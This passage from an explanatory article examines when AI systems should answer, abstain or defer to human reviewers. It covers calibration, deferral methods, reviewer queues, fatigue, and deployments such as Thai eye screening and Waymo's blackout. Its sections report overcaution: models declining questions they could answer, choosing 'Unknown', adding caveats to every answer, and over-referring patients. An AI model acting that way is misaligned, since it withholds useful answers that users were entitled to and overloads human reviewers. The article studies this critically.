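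The proposed fix is to make the model answer every training question and state its confidence, and to reward both accuracy and calibration. A confidence threshold applies only when someone uses the model, so the model's owner can change it without retraining. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

### "I don't know" as a training example

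Some developers teach abstention by example. In a method called R-Tuning, they find questions the model cannot answer, replace the correct answers with "I don't know", and train the model on the result. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a version of this method with training that used the three-way score at λ = 1. In that version, a question was labeled "I don't know" if the model failed all 256 attempts at it.

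Qwen2.5-7B answered four sets of factual questions without looking anything up. Before any training, it was right on 22.7% and wrong on 61.4%. After training on "I don't know" examples, it was wrong on only 11.3%, but right on only 9.8%. Training with the three-way score gave nearly the same error rate, 12.9%, and almost twice as many right answers, 18.6%. Training on "I don't know" examples therefore lost more than half of the right answers, and most of that loss was avoidable.

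A likely reason models decline when they know the answer is that training them to imitate examples of "I don't know" rewards those words without checking whether the model could have answered. The three-way score includes that check on every attempt. But the effect of the examples varies a lot. When Llama 3.1-8B was trained on such examples and had documents to consult, it abstained on only about 11% of questions and got 48.8% wrong.

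Changing a small share of a model's training examples can make it abstain more. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, replaced the responses in 2.5% of the training examples with abstentions, choosing examples that a statistical method had flagged as influential. All four models they tested then abstained more on unanswerable questions. Their main measure leaves out answerable questions, so it cannot show how many useful answers were lost.

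### An extra option called "Unknown"

The wording of a question can also make a model withhold an answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models a set of statements and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion was true or false. The statements proved or disproved every one of the 1,000 conclusions. The researchers then repeated the test with "Unknown" as a third option.

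Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%, and the models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of questions. The worst case was GPT-5.4-nano, whose accuracy on a set of artificial logic problems fell from 61.9% to 23.2%. On ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options, the same change lowered accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

The label on the abstention option had little effect. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", abstention rates changed by at most 6.2 points. One model's explanation for choosing "Cerulean" was that it served as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The option's position also made little difference. On repeated runs, the models abstained all three times on 66.1% of the questions they had declined, so the abstentions were not just random variation.

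The researchers asked the declined questions again without the option to decline. The models got 66.1% right, where random guessing would get 50%. If the models knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, they knew the answers to about 32% of the questions they had declined.

Whether the models should have answered depends on the penalty for an error. At λ = 1, a 66% chance of being right is well above the threshold, so abstaining lowers the expected score. At λ = 3, the threshold is 75%, so abstaining on these questions as a group is correct. When the models could abstain, they were right on about 91% of the questions they did answer, so they had mostly abstained on the harder ones.

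Some of these replies may not be admissions of ignorance. Both sets of logic questions normally include a third answer, "Unknown", for conclusions that the statements neither prove nor disprove. A model that fails to find a fifteen-step proof may wrongly conclude that none exists. This reading fits the models' own explanations, which attributed the reply to the question rather than to the model's ability in at least 94.6% of cases. It would also explain why multiple-choice questions about science or medicine were barely affected, since "the facts don't settle it" is seldom a natural answer to them. In either case, the operator doesn't get an answer that the system could have given.

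Ling and colleagues argue that the models' reasoning still contains the correct answers and that the final step overrides them. Their evidence from the written reasoning is mixed. A separate program classified each chain of reasoning by the conclusion it supported. It failed to find the right answer in 34.4% of cases without the extra option and 37.0% with it, so the reasoning changed far less than the answers did. But on the questions where the models abstained, 40.6% of the chains pointed to the right answer and 37.4% to the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reruns are better evidence that the models had some of the answers.

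The evidence from inside the models is indirect too. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can convert the state of each layer into a rough prediction of the next word. In Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 33 such readings, adding the "Unknown" option made that answer much more likely only in the last eight. The researchers inferred from this late rise and the reruns that the middle layers held the right choice between "true" and "false", but they did not check this.

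Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of good replies, seems to cause much of the needless abstention. Adding the option to answer "Unknown" raised that answer's log-probability at the final layer by 11.7 in the instruction-tuned version of Olmo, by 5.4 in the version without instruction tuning, and by 0.6 in a version trained only by trial and reward. In the two smallest Gemma 4 models, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and needless abstention. On the artificial logic problems, each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 more points of needless abstention.

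This gap had largely closed in the Gemma models with 26 and 31 billion parameters, partly because the larger untuned models abstained more. Size alone therefore does not remove the habit. Ling and colleagues suspect the training examples are the cause. "I don't know" looks the same in an example whether the question had no answer or was too hard, so a model may learn that abstaining is acceptable whenever the reasoning gets difficult. The researchers did not test this by changing the examples.

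### Models that answer unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* found models answering questions they should have declined. It tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 with no definite answer. One is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. The share of these questions that models correctly declined ranged from nearly all on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on one set of medical questions. Larger models did no better. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. When models did abstain, they were usually right to.

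*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) reports consistent results from three Qwen3 models tested on mathematics, history and science questions, some of them unanswerable because a necessary fact was missing. The two larger models answered over half of the unanswerable questions and never declined an answerable one. They often identified the problem but answered anyway. When Qwen3-4B's reasoning stated that a fact was missing, the model still made one up and answered more than 40% of the time.

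The two lines of research measured different errors, and the rates can be set side by side:

| Test | Abstained when an answer existed | Abstained when none existed |
|---|---|---|
| Three commercial models, "Unknown" offered as an option (Ling and colleagues) | 34.5% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, no mention of abstaining (Li and Gu) | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, told to abstain if the question is unanswerable (Li and Gu) | 0.6% | 74.8% |
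| Qwen3-4B after brief training on one unanswerable problem (Li and Gu) | 3.2% | 86.1% |

The first and last rows have almost equal results on unanswerable questions, but the needless abstention rate is about ten times higher in the first. The tests used different models and questions, so they don't allow a fair comparison of the methods. The last row does show that a model can decline most unanswerable questions without declining a third of the answerable ones.

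Differences in the prompt and the type of question help explain how both findings can hold. Listing "Unknown" beside "True" and "False" makes it a candidate answer, while an open question encourages the model to attempt an answer. A missing fact in a word problem can be spotted in one sentence, but telling an unprovable conclusion from one that is merely hard to prove may require working through the whole proof.

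The stages of training also have opposing effects on abstention. *AbstentionBench* followed one model through its training and found that the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. This matches the Olmo results, where adding the extra option hardly affected the version trained by reward and affected the instruction-tuned version most. A model that has gone through both stages can have both tendencies, and the prompt may determine which one appears.

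*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly ten models leaned towards answering and towards abstaining just before they wrote their first word. On average, the models leaned towards answering on 27% of unanswerable questions. The parts of the network that favour answering acted early, while the parts that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. In Olmo, the pull towards "Unknown" also came late, but it was strong enough to replace answers the model could have given. A link between the two findings is plausible but only a guess, because the studies examined different models with different methods.

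Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small separate program to decide whether the model should answer, using the relevant parts of each network. Its decisions were 12.2 points more accurate than the model's own leaning, and it cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The models therefore contained information about which questions they could answer but did not use it in their replies. Adjusting a threshold alone reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, but better use of this information could reduce both.

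### Caveats and "see a professional"

A score with only three outcomes leaves out the hedged answer, although Kalai and colleagues point out that models can signal uncertainty by hedging, omitting details or asking a question. The same kind of arithmetic shows when a hedge pays. Suppose a caveat reduces the penalty for a wrong answer by s points and reduces the reward for a right answer by c points. Adding it pays when

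p < s/(s + c)

If graders deduct half a point less for a wrong answer when it is hedged, and a tenth of a point for a needless caveat on a correct one, hedging raises the model's expected score whenever its confidence is below 83%. If they deduct nothing for needless caveats, hedging raises the expected score unless the model is certain. Graders who consider each caveat harmless can therefore train a model to add one to every answer.

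In medicine, a model can hedge by saying "see a professional," which is easy to defend and fits almost any complaint. Suppose a grader takes off 9 points when the model misses an illness that needed a doctor and 1 point when it sends someone to a doctor needlessly. The model then scores best by recommending a visit whenever the chance of such an illness is above 10%, which is reasonable. If the grader ignores needless visits, the model scores best by recommending one to everybody, and the advice no longer tells patients anything about their own case.

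In the test of ChatGPT Health described earlier, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the tool over-referred in 65% of its responses to minor complaints and under-referred in 52% of its responses to emergencies, though the emergencies came from only four written cases. A tool that told everyone to see a doctor within a day or two would have over-referred every minor complaint and under-referred every emergency. ChatGPT Health made these errors less often, but its mistakes also leaned towards the middle option.

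Making such a tool more cautious across the board would help people with emergencies but send even more people with minor complaints to a clinic. To fix both errors, the tool has to distinguish the two groups better. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI trained the tool, so their test cannot show that graders' habits caused either error.

Developers also write down how they want their models to handle uncertainty. OpenAI says that under its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, it is better for a model to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. That is good advice for a model like o4-mini, which answered 99% of the SimpleQA questions and got three quarters of them wrong. But as a general rule it needs a threshold for when to answer, because even an answer that is 95% likely to be right "may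 be wrong". Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and stating the penalty for a wrong answer that corresponds to that threshold.

Developers would also need to measure needless abstention directly. The SimpleQA figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini separate right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which is much more useful than accuracy alone. But they do not show how many of the declined questions, 52% of the total, the model would have got right. Forcing an answer to each one, as Che and Ling did in their experiments, would show this. If 10% of the forced answers were right, declining was the better choice at λ = 1. If 70% were right, the model was withholding answers that users could have used.

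## Passing cases to people who have limited time

In the thousand-case example, each review counted as 0.05 of an error, whether the tool deferred one case or four hundred. But a reviewer's time is limited, so each extra deferral delays the others or leaves less attention for them. A tool can therefore make the overall result worse even if it sends every case to a more accurate reviewer.

### Learning to defer

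Unlike a simple confidence threshold, *learning to defer* methods take into account how good the person is at the cases they receive.

A learning-to-defer system has two parts. A classifier predicts the answer, and a second function, the router, sends each case either to the classifier or to the expert. Developers train the system on past cases for which they know both the true answer and the expert's answer. The loss on each case is

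(1 − d) × t + d × x

Here d is 1 if the router defers and 0 if it doesn't, t is 1 if the classifier is wrong, and x is 1 if the expert is wrong. The loss counts only the mistake of whichever of the two handles the case. Training aims to minimise the average loss, using a smoother formula that is easier to optimise.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) state that the best possible rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on that case. This is the same as the earlier rule, p > h − r/E, when reviews are free and h has a separate value for each case. The table compares this rule with a 75% threshold on three invented photographs.

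| Photograph | Tool's chance of being right | Dermatologist's chance | 75% threshold | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual mole | 70% | 95% | Defer | Defer |
| Blurred mole | 70% | 60% | Defer | Answer |
| Rare lesion that the dermatologist knows well | 85% | 98% | Answer | Defer |

On average, the threshold gets 2.40 of the three cases right, and learning to defer gets 2.63. The threshold does worse because it sends the dermatologist a photograph that nobody can read well and does not pass on a case that the dermatologist would almost certainly get right.

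Deferral of this kind can outperform both the tool and the person. CoDoC, a system that Google researchers described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, learns from past cases when to pass a patient's scan to a clinician, based on an existing diagnostic tool's confidence score. On past scans from a British breast-screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual procedure, in which two people read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. It missed no larger a share of cancers and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. These results come from simulations that used stored scans and the clinicians' recorded decisions, so they don't show how clinicians would perform if they saw only the deferred cases.

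Some methods train the classifier and the router together, so that the classifier can specialise in the cases it will keep. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) argues against this for practical use, because a classifier trained this way does worst on the cases meant for experts and has to answer them itself when the experts are away or busy. The paper recommends training the two parts separately, so that the classifier can still stand in for the experts.

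Most work on learning to defer assumes that the expert is always available and equally accurate at any workload. Alves and colleagues point out that if one expert is better than the classifier and every other expert on every case, the standard rule sends all cases to that person.

### What a queue does

Suppose one reviewer can clear 60 deferred cases an hour. If cases arrive at random, the average time from deferral to decision is

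1 / (s − a) hours

where s is the number of cases the reviewer can clear in an hour and a is the number that arrive.

| Cases deferred per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number of cases waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 45 | 75% | 4 minutes | 3 |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes | 9 |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 19 |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour | 59 |
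| 60 or more | 100% | No stable average | Grows without limit |

A small change in the threshold can therefore cause a large delay. If the tool handles 300 cases an hour, deferring 15% of them produces 45 reviews an hour and a four-minute turnaround. Deferring 19% produces 57 reviews and a 20-minute turnaround, and at 20% the queue never stabilizes.

The formula assumes a single reviewer who takes no breaks, cases that arrive independently at a steady average rate, and review times that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, so most are short and a few are much longer. If every review took exactly a minute, the average at 57 arrivals an hour would be 10.5 minutes instead of 20. If the cases also arrived at even intervals, none would have to wait. Delays build up when several cases arrive together or one takes unusually long, because a reviewer who is busy 95% of the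 time has almost no spare time to catch up.

The figures are also long-run averages. At 57 arrivals an hour, a queue that starts the morning empty takes more than a working day to approach its average length, so a reviewer who clears the backlog every night would see shorter delays. But meetings, tiredness, and interruptions from the tool itself may make delays longer than the formula predicts.

Deferring a case also delays the cases behind it, so its own wait understates the total delay it causes. At 45 arrivals an hour, an extra deferred case spends four minutes in the system on average but adds about 16 minutes to the total time that all cases spend there. At 57 an hour, it spends 20 minutes there and adds almost seven hours to the total. A developer who sets the threshold using the average wait will therefore defer too many cases when the reviewer is busy.

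A burst of cases can also create a backlog that lasts for hours. Suppose a reviewer can handle 60 cases an hour, and arrivals jump from their usual 45 an hour to 120 for one hour. The reviewer falls about 60 cases behind. When arrivals return to normal, the backlog shrinks by only 15 cases an hour, so clearing it takes about four hours.

In Chow's rule, A, the penalty for an abstention, therefore depends on how often the tool abstains. A threshold of 70% may be right when the reviewer is idle but far too high when 30 cases are waiting. The tool needs current information about the queue, or at least a limit on how many cases it can add.

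### Sharing out a fixed number of reviews

When people can review only a few cases, the tool should defer the ones where a person's review would improve the decision most. These are not necessarily the cases where the tool is least confident, or the first to arrive where the person would do better than the tool.

Suppose two cases arrive and the expert has time for one. The tool is 80% likely to be right on the first and 55% on the second, while the expert is 95% and 90% likely to be right. A system that defers whenever the expert is better sends the first case to the expert, who then has no time for the second, so the tool answers it. Together they get 1.50 cases right on average. If the tool instead answers the first case and defers the second, they get 1.70 right, because the expert raises the chance of a correct answer by 35 percentage points on the second case and only 15 on the first.

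With many cases, the owner can apply the same idea by raising r, the penalty for using a reviewer's time, in the rule p > h − r/E until the number of deferrals fits the hours available. A penalty set in advance does not work well if the number of reviewers changes from day to day, so Alves and colleagues apply the limits while the system is in use.

A method called DeCCaF assigns cases in three steps. A classifier estimates how likely its own answer is to be right on each case. A second model estimates how likely each expert is to be right, based on that expert's past decisions. An optimisation program then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's work, without exceeding anyone's capacity. DeCCaF needs only one expert's decision on each past case, whereas some earlier methods required every expert to have judged every training case, which few organisations could arrange.

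Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial applications for bank accounts, generated from anonymised real ones. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the system shared them among a classifier and nine simulated fraud analysts. DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. In one typical scenario, the average cost per 100 alerts was 3.4 with DeCCaF, 3.63 with a rival method that gave each alert to whichever decision maker looked best among those with capacity left, 4.0 when the system shared the alerts out at random, and 4.58 when the classifier decided everything.

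Much of the benefit in that scenario came from involving the analysts at all, and better routing then roughly doubled that gain. But in one of the six scenarios, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. Routing depends on predicting which analyst will get a case right, and in the two scenarios where false alarms were penalized least, the model of the analysts was no better than chance at ranking how likely they were to be right.

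The experiment also required the classifier to take about a tenth of the alerts, the same share as each analyst. A real classifier could take far more, and its owner usually wants to know how few cases people need to see. DeCCaF also optimises the assignment of a whole batch of cases at once. Waiting until the evening to assign the day's fraud alerts may be acceptable, but an emergency department cannot make its patients wait for a batch.

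A system that routes cases well may send the hardest ones to the best analyst. That analyst's error rate will then rise, and a manager who compares error rates may conclude that the analyst has become worse. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and show whether anyone's skills had changed.

### Reviewers who get tired

A reviewer can keep up with a queue and still become less accurate. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy scans correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites another study, in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings.

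Because reviewers tire, their average accuracy is the wrong number to compare with the tool's. Suppose a reviewer is right on 95% of the first 50 cases and 75% of the next 50, while the tool is right on 80% throughout. The reviewer averages 85% over the 100 cases, so a system that assumes constant accuracy defers all of them and gets 85 right. Deferring only the first 50 gets 87.5 right and halves the reviewer's work.

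FALCON, a method from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, counts the cases that the person has handled in the session. The router receives this count with each new image. It learns by trial and reward over long simulated sessions, in which every deferral makes the simulated expert slightly more tired. The developer sets lower and upper limits on the expert's workload, and training penalises the router for going outside them.

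The simulated experts improved briefly and then declined. The table shows results on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, on which the classifier alone was 65% accurate. Each figure is accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage, from the expert deciding every case to the classifier deciding every case.

| Simulated expert | Best method that ignored fatigue | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
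| Stays above 80% accuracy | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Tires at a normal rate | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Falls from over 90% to under 50% within 80 cases | 67.4% | 72.4% |

FALCON gained less than one point with the steady expert and five points with the expert who tired fastest, as one would expect if its advantage comes from tracking fatigue. On three other sets of images, with a range of fatigue patterns, it beat the best rival by 0.9 to 1.5 points. It also beat the other methods on a set of tissue images with a simulated expert who declined from 78% to 66%, as the radiologists had.

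These tests used simulated experts, not people. In the simulation, every image was equally hard and tiring, and experts recovered only between sessions. A real radiologist may tire more from ten difficult scans than from thirty easy ones and recover during a lunch break. The gains in a real workplace therefore depend on how closely it resembles the simulation.

Mou and colleagues' router learns how an expert's accuracy tends to change over a session, instead of assuming a particular fatigue curve. It also receives the results of recent deferred cases when these are available. They tested it with three simulated experts, each following the accuracy pattern of a person who had labeled pictures for an earlier study. Ordinary learning to defer got 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% of pictures right with the three experts. Their method got 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%, which was better than either the classifier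 or the expert alone.

The researchers then replaced the simulated experts with the three people's actual answers. The improvements were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, close to those in the simulation. With only 200 answers per person, the smallest improvement could be due to chance. These results are still better evidence than results from simulated experts, because real people make more mistakes on some pictures than on others. But the three people had labeled the pictures before the system existed, so the test can't show how deferral would have changed their fatigue or judgement.

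Most of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern, since accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points when the router received no results. A hospital whose staff tire predictably might therefore get much of the benefit from a simple timetable that defers fewer cases late in a shift. Recent results mattered more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. They are available only for deferred cases, though, so a router that stops deferring to a tired expert cannot detect when that expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to that expert to check.

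These methods have risks that accuracy figures don't measure. When the router classifies the person as unreliable, the tool decides more cases with less human oversight, so any fault in the tool does more damage. Hourly records of a worker's accuracy could also be used for surveillance. Mou and colleagues recommend using the records only for routing and letting experts override the system.

### Eye clinics in Thailand

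Google's trial of an eye-screening tool in Thailand shows what can happen when a tool defers to specialists who are already scarce. Diabetes can damage the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and early treatment can prevent blindness. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year but had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The tool could assess a picture in under ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy.

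Google put the tool in 11 clinics. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses there used it, through observation and interviews. They found that the tool required better images than the clinics could always provide. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the tool rejected more than a fifth of the images.

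At first, when the tool rejected an image, the clinic automatically referred the patient to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's wages or finding transport. Some nurses believed that the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes and that the trips were unnecessary. They also spent time retaking or editing pictures so the tool would accept them. Under the old system, a specialist would have looked at the referred patients' pictures without the patients having to travel, so in that respect the new system was worse for them.

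The strain would have been much greater on a national scale, where a rejection rate that looks tolerable in one clinic could overwhelm specialists. Screening 60% of 4.5 million people means 2.7 million patients a year. If the tool had rejected the pictures of a fifth of them, it would have produced 540,000 referrals. Each specialist would have received 2,700 of these a year, or about 11 extra patients every working day, in addition to patients whose pictures showed disease. This calculation assumes that a fifth of images means a fifth of patients, though retakes could reduce that share.

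Slow internet connections added to the delays caused by deferral, because the tool sent images online for processing. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that staff could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), a Google researcher explains that the team changed the trial's fallback so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected picture alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. The tool could keep the same threshold and abstain on the same images, but a specialist now reviewed the file after each abstention, so not every patient had to travel. This still uses specialists' time, though probably much less than a full appointment.

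### How many rejections were necessary?

A blurred photograph can hide disease, so some of the rejections were surely right. The best available estimate of how many were wrong comes from India, where the same Google system has screened more than 600,000 people. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, compared the tool's decisions on 4,537 images with those of a panel of three ophthalmologists. The tool rejected 947 images (20.9%) as too poor to assess for retinopathy, while the ophthalmologists rejected 596 (13.1%).

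The ophthalmologists could therefore read the images in at least 351 (37%) of the tool's 947 rejections. This does not prove that the tool could have read them, because Brant and colleagues measured its accuracy only on images it accepted, and its developers had set a strict quality threshold to keep that accuracy high. The result does support the Thai remedy, because an ophthalmologist could have settled many of the rejected cases from the pictures, without seeing the patient.

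Strictness also affected some patients more than others. In the Indian study, 32.5% of images from people over 60 were unreadable, compared with 14.9% of those from younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest that cloudy eyes and pupils that do not open fully may explain the difference. A clinic with many older patients would therefore need more specialist time, even with the same tool and threshold.

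*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared two other eye-screening tools on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre. IDx-DR gave no result for 25.5% of patients because of image quality. RetCAD scored everyone who had an image and added a warning when the quality was poor. The researchers worked out what would happen if the centre referred every patient with a positive result or no usable result.

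| Tool | Patients referred | Severe cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 900 | 2 |
| RetCAD, manufacturer's threshold | 369 | 13 |
| RetCAD, lower threshold for referral | 766 | 2 |

The first two rows support abstaining, because RetCAD needed less than half as many referrals as IDx-DR but missed 11 more people with severe disease. With a lower referral threshold, RetCAD missed as few severe cases as IDx-DR and still needed 134 fewer referrals. Its scores on poor images evidently contained useful information that rejecting those images would have discarded.

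The comparison is biased in favour of the last row, because Poschkamp and colleagues chose the lower threshold using the same patients they then tested it on. The tools also differ in other ways besides how they handle poor images. But a clinic could still use the study's method to check whether its tool rejects too many images, by having the tool score every image and comparing the scores with the results of a full eye examination.

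### Accurate screening and scarce treatment

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study of the Google tool. It followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand from December 2018 to March 2020. The tool detected 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who checked its work. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without sight-threatening disease.

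The tool was thus at least as good at detection as the specialists it deferred to. This strengthens the case for letting it answer more often, although its accuracy on clear images is weak evidence of its accuracy on poor ones. Specialists also looked at every image during the study as a safety measure, so the trial did not test whether the tool would save them time.

Altogether, the sites referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%. The reasons included retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, poor eyesight and images that the tool could not grade. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) argue that more efficient use of staff was implied but unproven. They also warn that patients might be unable to get specialist care after a referral. If so, referring more people would not save more people's sight, however accurate the screening.

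Google has since expanded the programme. In *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (2025), its Thai office announced a plan with Perceptra to support about a million screenings in poorer communities over ten years. That averages 100,000 a year, so each percentage-point increase in the rejection rate would mean 1,000 more patients annually needing a retake, a remote review or an appointment.

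### A blackout in San Francisco

Deferrals in the Thai clinics arrived throughout the year, but Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco produced a rush of them on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation contributed to a blackout that cut power to about 130,000 customers and left traffic lights dark across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, adding to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service that evening.

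Waymo's robotaxis can ask remote staff for help with unusual situations. These requests are deferrals, and they go into a queue. The cars aren't decision aids, though, because they drive themselves and nobody inside uses their output to choose what to do.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars were already programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car sometimes sent staff a request to confirm its choice before going ahead. The blackout caused a spike in these requests, which backed up, and some cars waited in the road for a reply. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

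The formula for a queue assumes that cases arrive independently, but in a blackout many traffic lights fail at once, and hundreds of cars request help within minutes for the same reason. A team with staff to spare on an ordinary day can then have far too few.

When a system asks for help too often, the people who answer can fall far behind. Suppose 500 driverless cars share five remote workers, who can answer a total of 300 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every five hours of driving, which makes at most 100 requests an hour. In a blackout, each car asks once every 20 minutes of driving, at junctions where the traffic lights have failed. The queue then grows until about 400 cars are waiting and 100 are moving, because 100 moving cars make 300 requests an hour. Each request waits about 80 minutes. If the cars handled nine in ten of these junctions without asking,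 they would make at most 150 requests an hour, and the same five workers could keep up.

Whether the cars over-abstained by asking for confirmation depends partly on how quickly staff replied. A second opinion that arrives in two seconds may prevent a crash and barely delays the car. When the reply takes many minutes, the car sits still in the meantime and can block buses and ambulances. In its account, Waymo gives the number of junctions that the cars crossed, but not how many requests they made or how often staff corrected them. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much the confirmations improved safety.

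Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless car safety, told Reuters that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads, and that regulators should demand proof that companies could handle one. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and a former federal safety adviser, called for federal regulation of remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures.

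Waymo's fix was to reduce the number of requests. It said it would update the whole fleet so that the cars have information about power cuts and can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures. Cummings's proposal would instead increase the number of people available to answer requests.

For blackouts, Waymo's approach looks better, because the cars could usually handle the junctions and no affordable number of staff could answer an entire fleet at once. It helps less in an event the engineers have not anticipated, when many cars might really need help at the same time. Extra staff would be useful then, and so would a safe default for requests that go unanswered. During the blackout, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park. If a car did this by itself after a minute without a reply, it would still be stuck, but it would be less likely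 to block an ambulance.

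## How people decide after the system abstains

Researchers who estimate the benefit of abstention usually assume that people who know the system has abstained will decide as they would have without it. The thousand-case example relied on this assumption when it set the reviewer's accuracy at 75% whatever the tool did. Most tests of learning to defer, including CoDoC's, also rely on it because they reuse decisions that people made without the tool.

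Deferring the 100 hardest of the thousand cases cut the total cost from 135 to 120, assuming that deferral did not affect the reviewer's 75% accuracy on them. If deferral lowered that accuracy to 65%, the total would be 130, and two thirds of the saving would disappear.

Abstention could affect people's decisions in two ways. People may read a meaning into the abstention notice that the developers did not intend. By abstaining, the system also selects which cases reach them, and an unusual mix of cases can change how well they decide.

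### "The model defers to you"

The assumption partly failed in a survey of 259 American clinicians by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*. The clinicians read about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. Its three common causes are pneumonia, for which the standard treatment is antibiotics; heart failure, treated with intravenous diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), treated with steroids. A patient may have any combination of the three or none, so each patient calls for three yes-or-no decisions, and a tool can answer some of them and abstain on the rest.

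Each clinician worked through nine cases from a pool of 45 based on real patients, with the history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The first three came without AI. The other six came with a tool that scored each possible cause from 0 (unlikely) to 100 (likely). The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of the scores the researchers withheld. Before continuing, this second group had to confirm that a deferral meant the tool might or might not have rated the condition as likely, and that they should make their own assessment.

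The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which of the tool's 135 predictions to withhold. The tool was right on only about 10% of the 28 they picked and about 91% of the other 107. The table shows how clinicians did on the 28.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
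| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(Each row comes from a separate statistical model, so the error rates do not fit the accuracies exactly.)

Seeing the bad predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by ten points, and withholding them recovered nearly all of that loss. The team had named diagnostic accuracy in advance as its main outcome, and on that measure the assumption roughly holds. However, when the predictions were withheld, clinicians made fewer false diagnoses and missed more real ones than they did with no AI. Neither change was statistically significant, but together they suggest that clinicians became readier to say that a condition was absent, rather than worse at recognising it.

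The treatment results are less reassuring. Accuracy recovered only 5 of the 12 points lost to the bad predictions, although the remaining gap was not statistically significant. Clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments with abstention, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant difference. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating this condition may do more harm than overtreating it.

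This evidence is weaker than it first looks. Of the six measures, only missed treatments differed significantly between abstention and having no AI, and with six comparisons there is more than a 5% chance that at least one will appear significant by luck.

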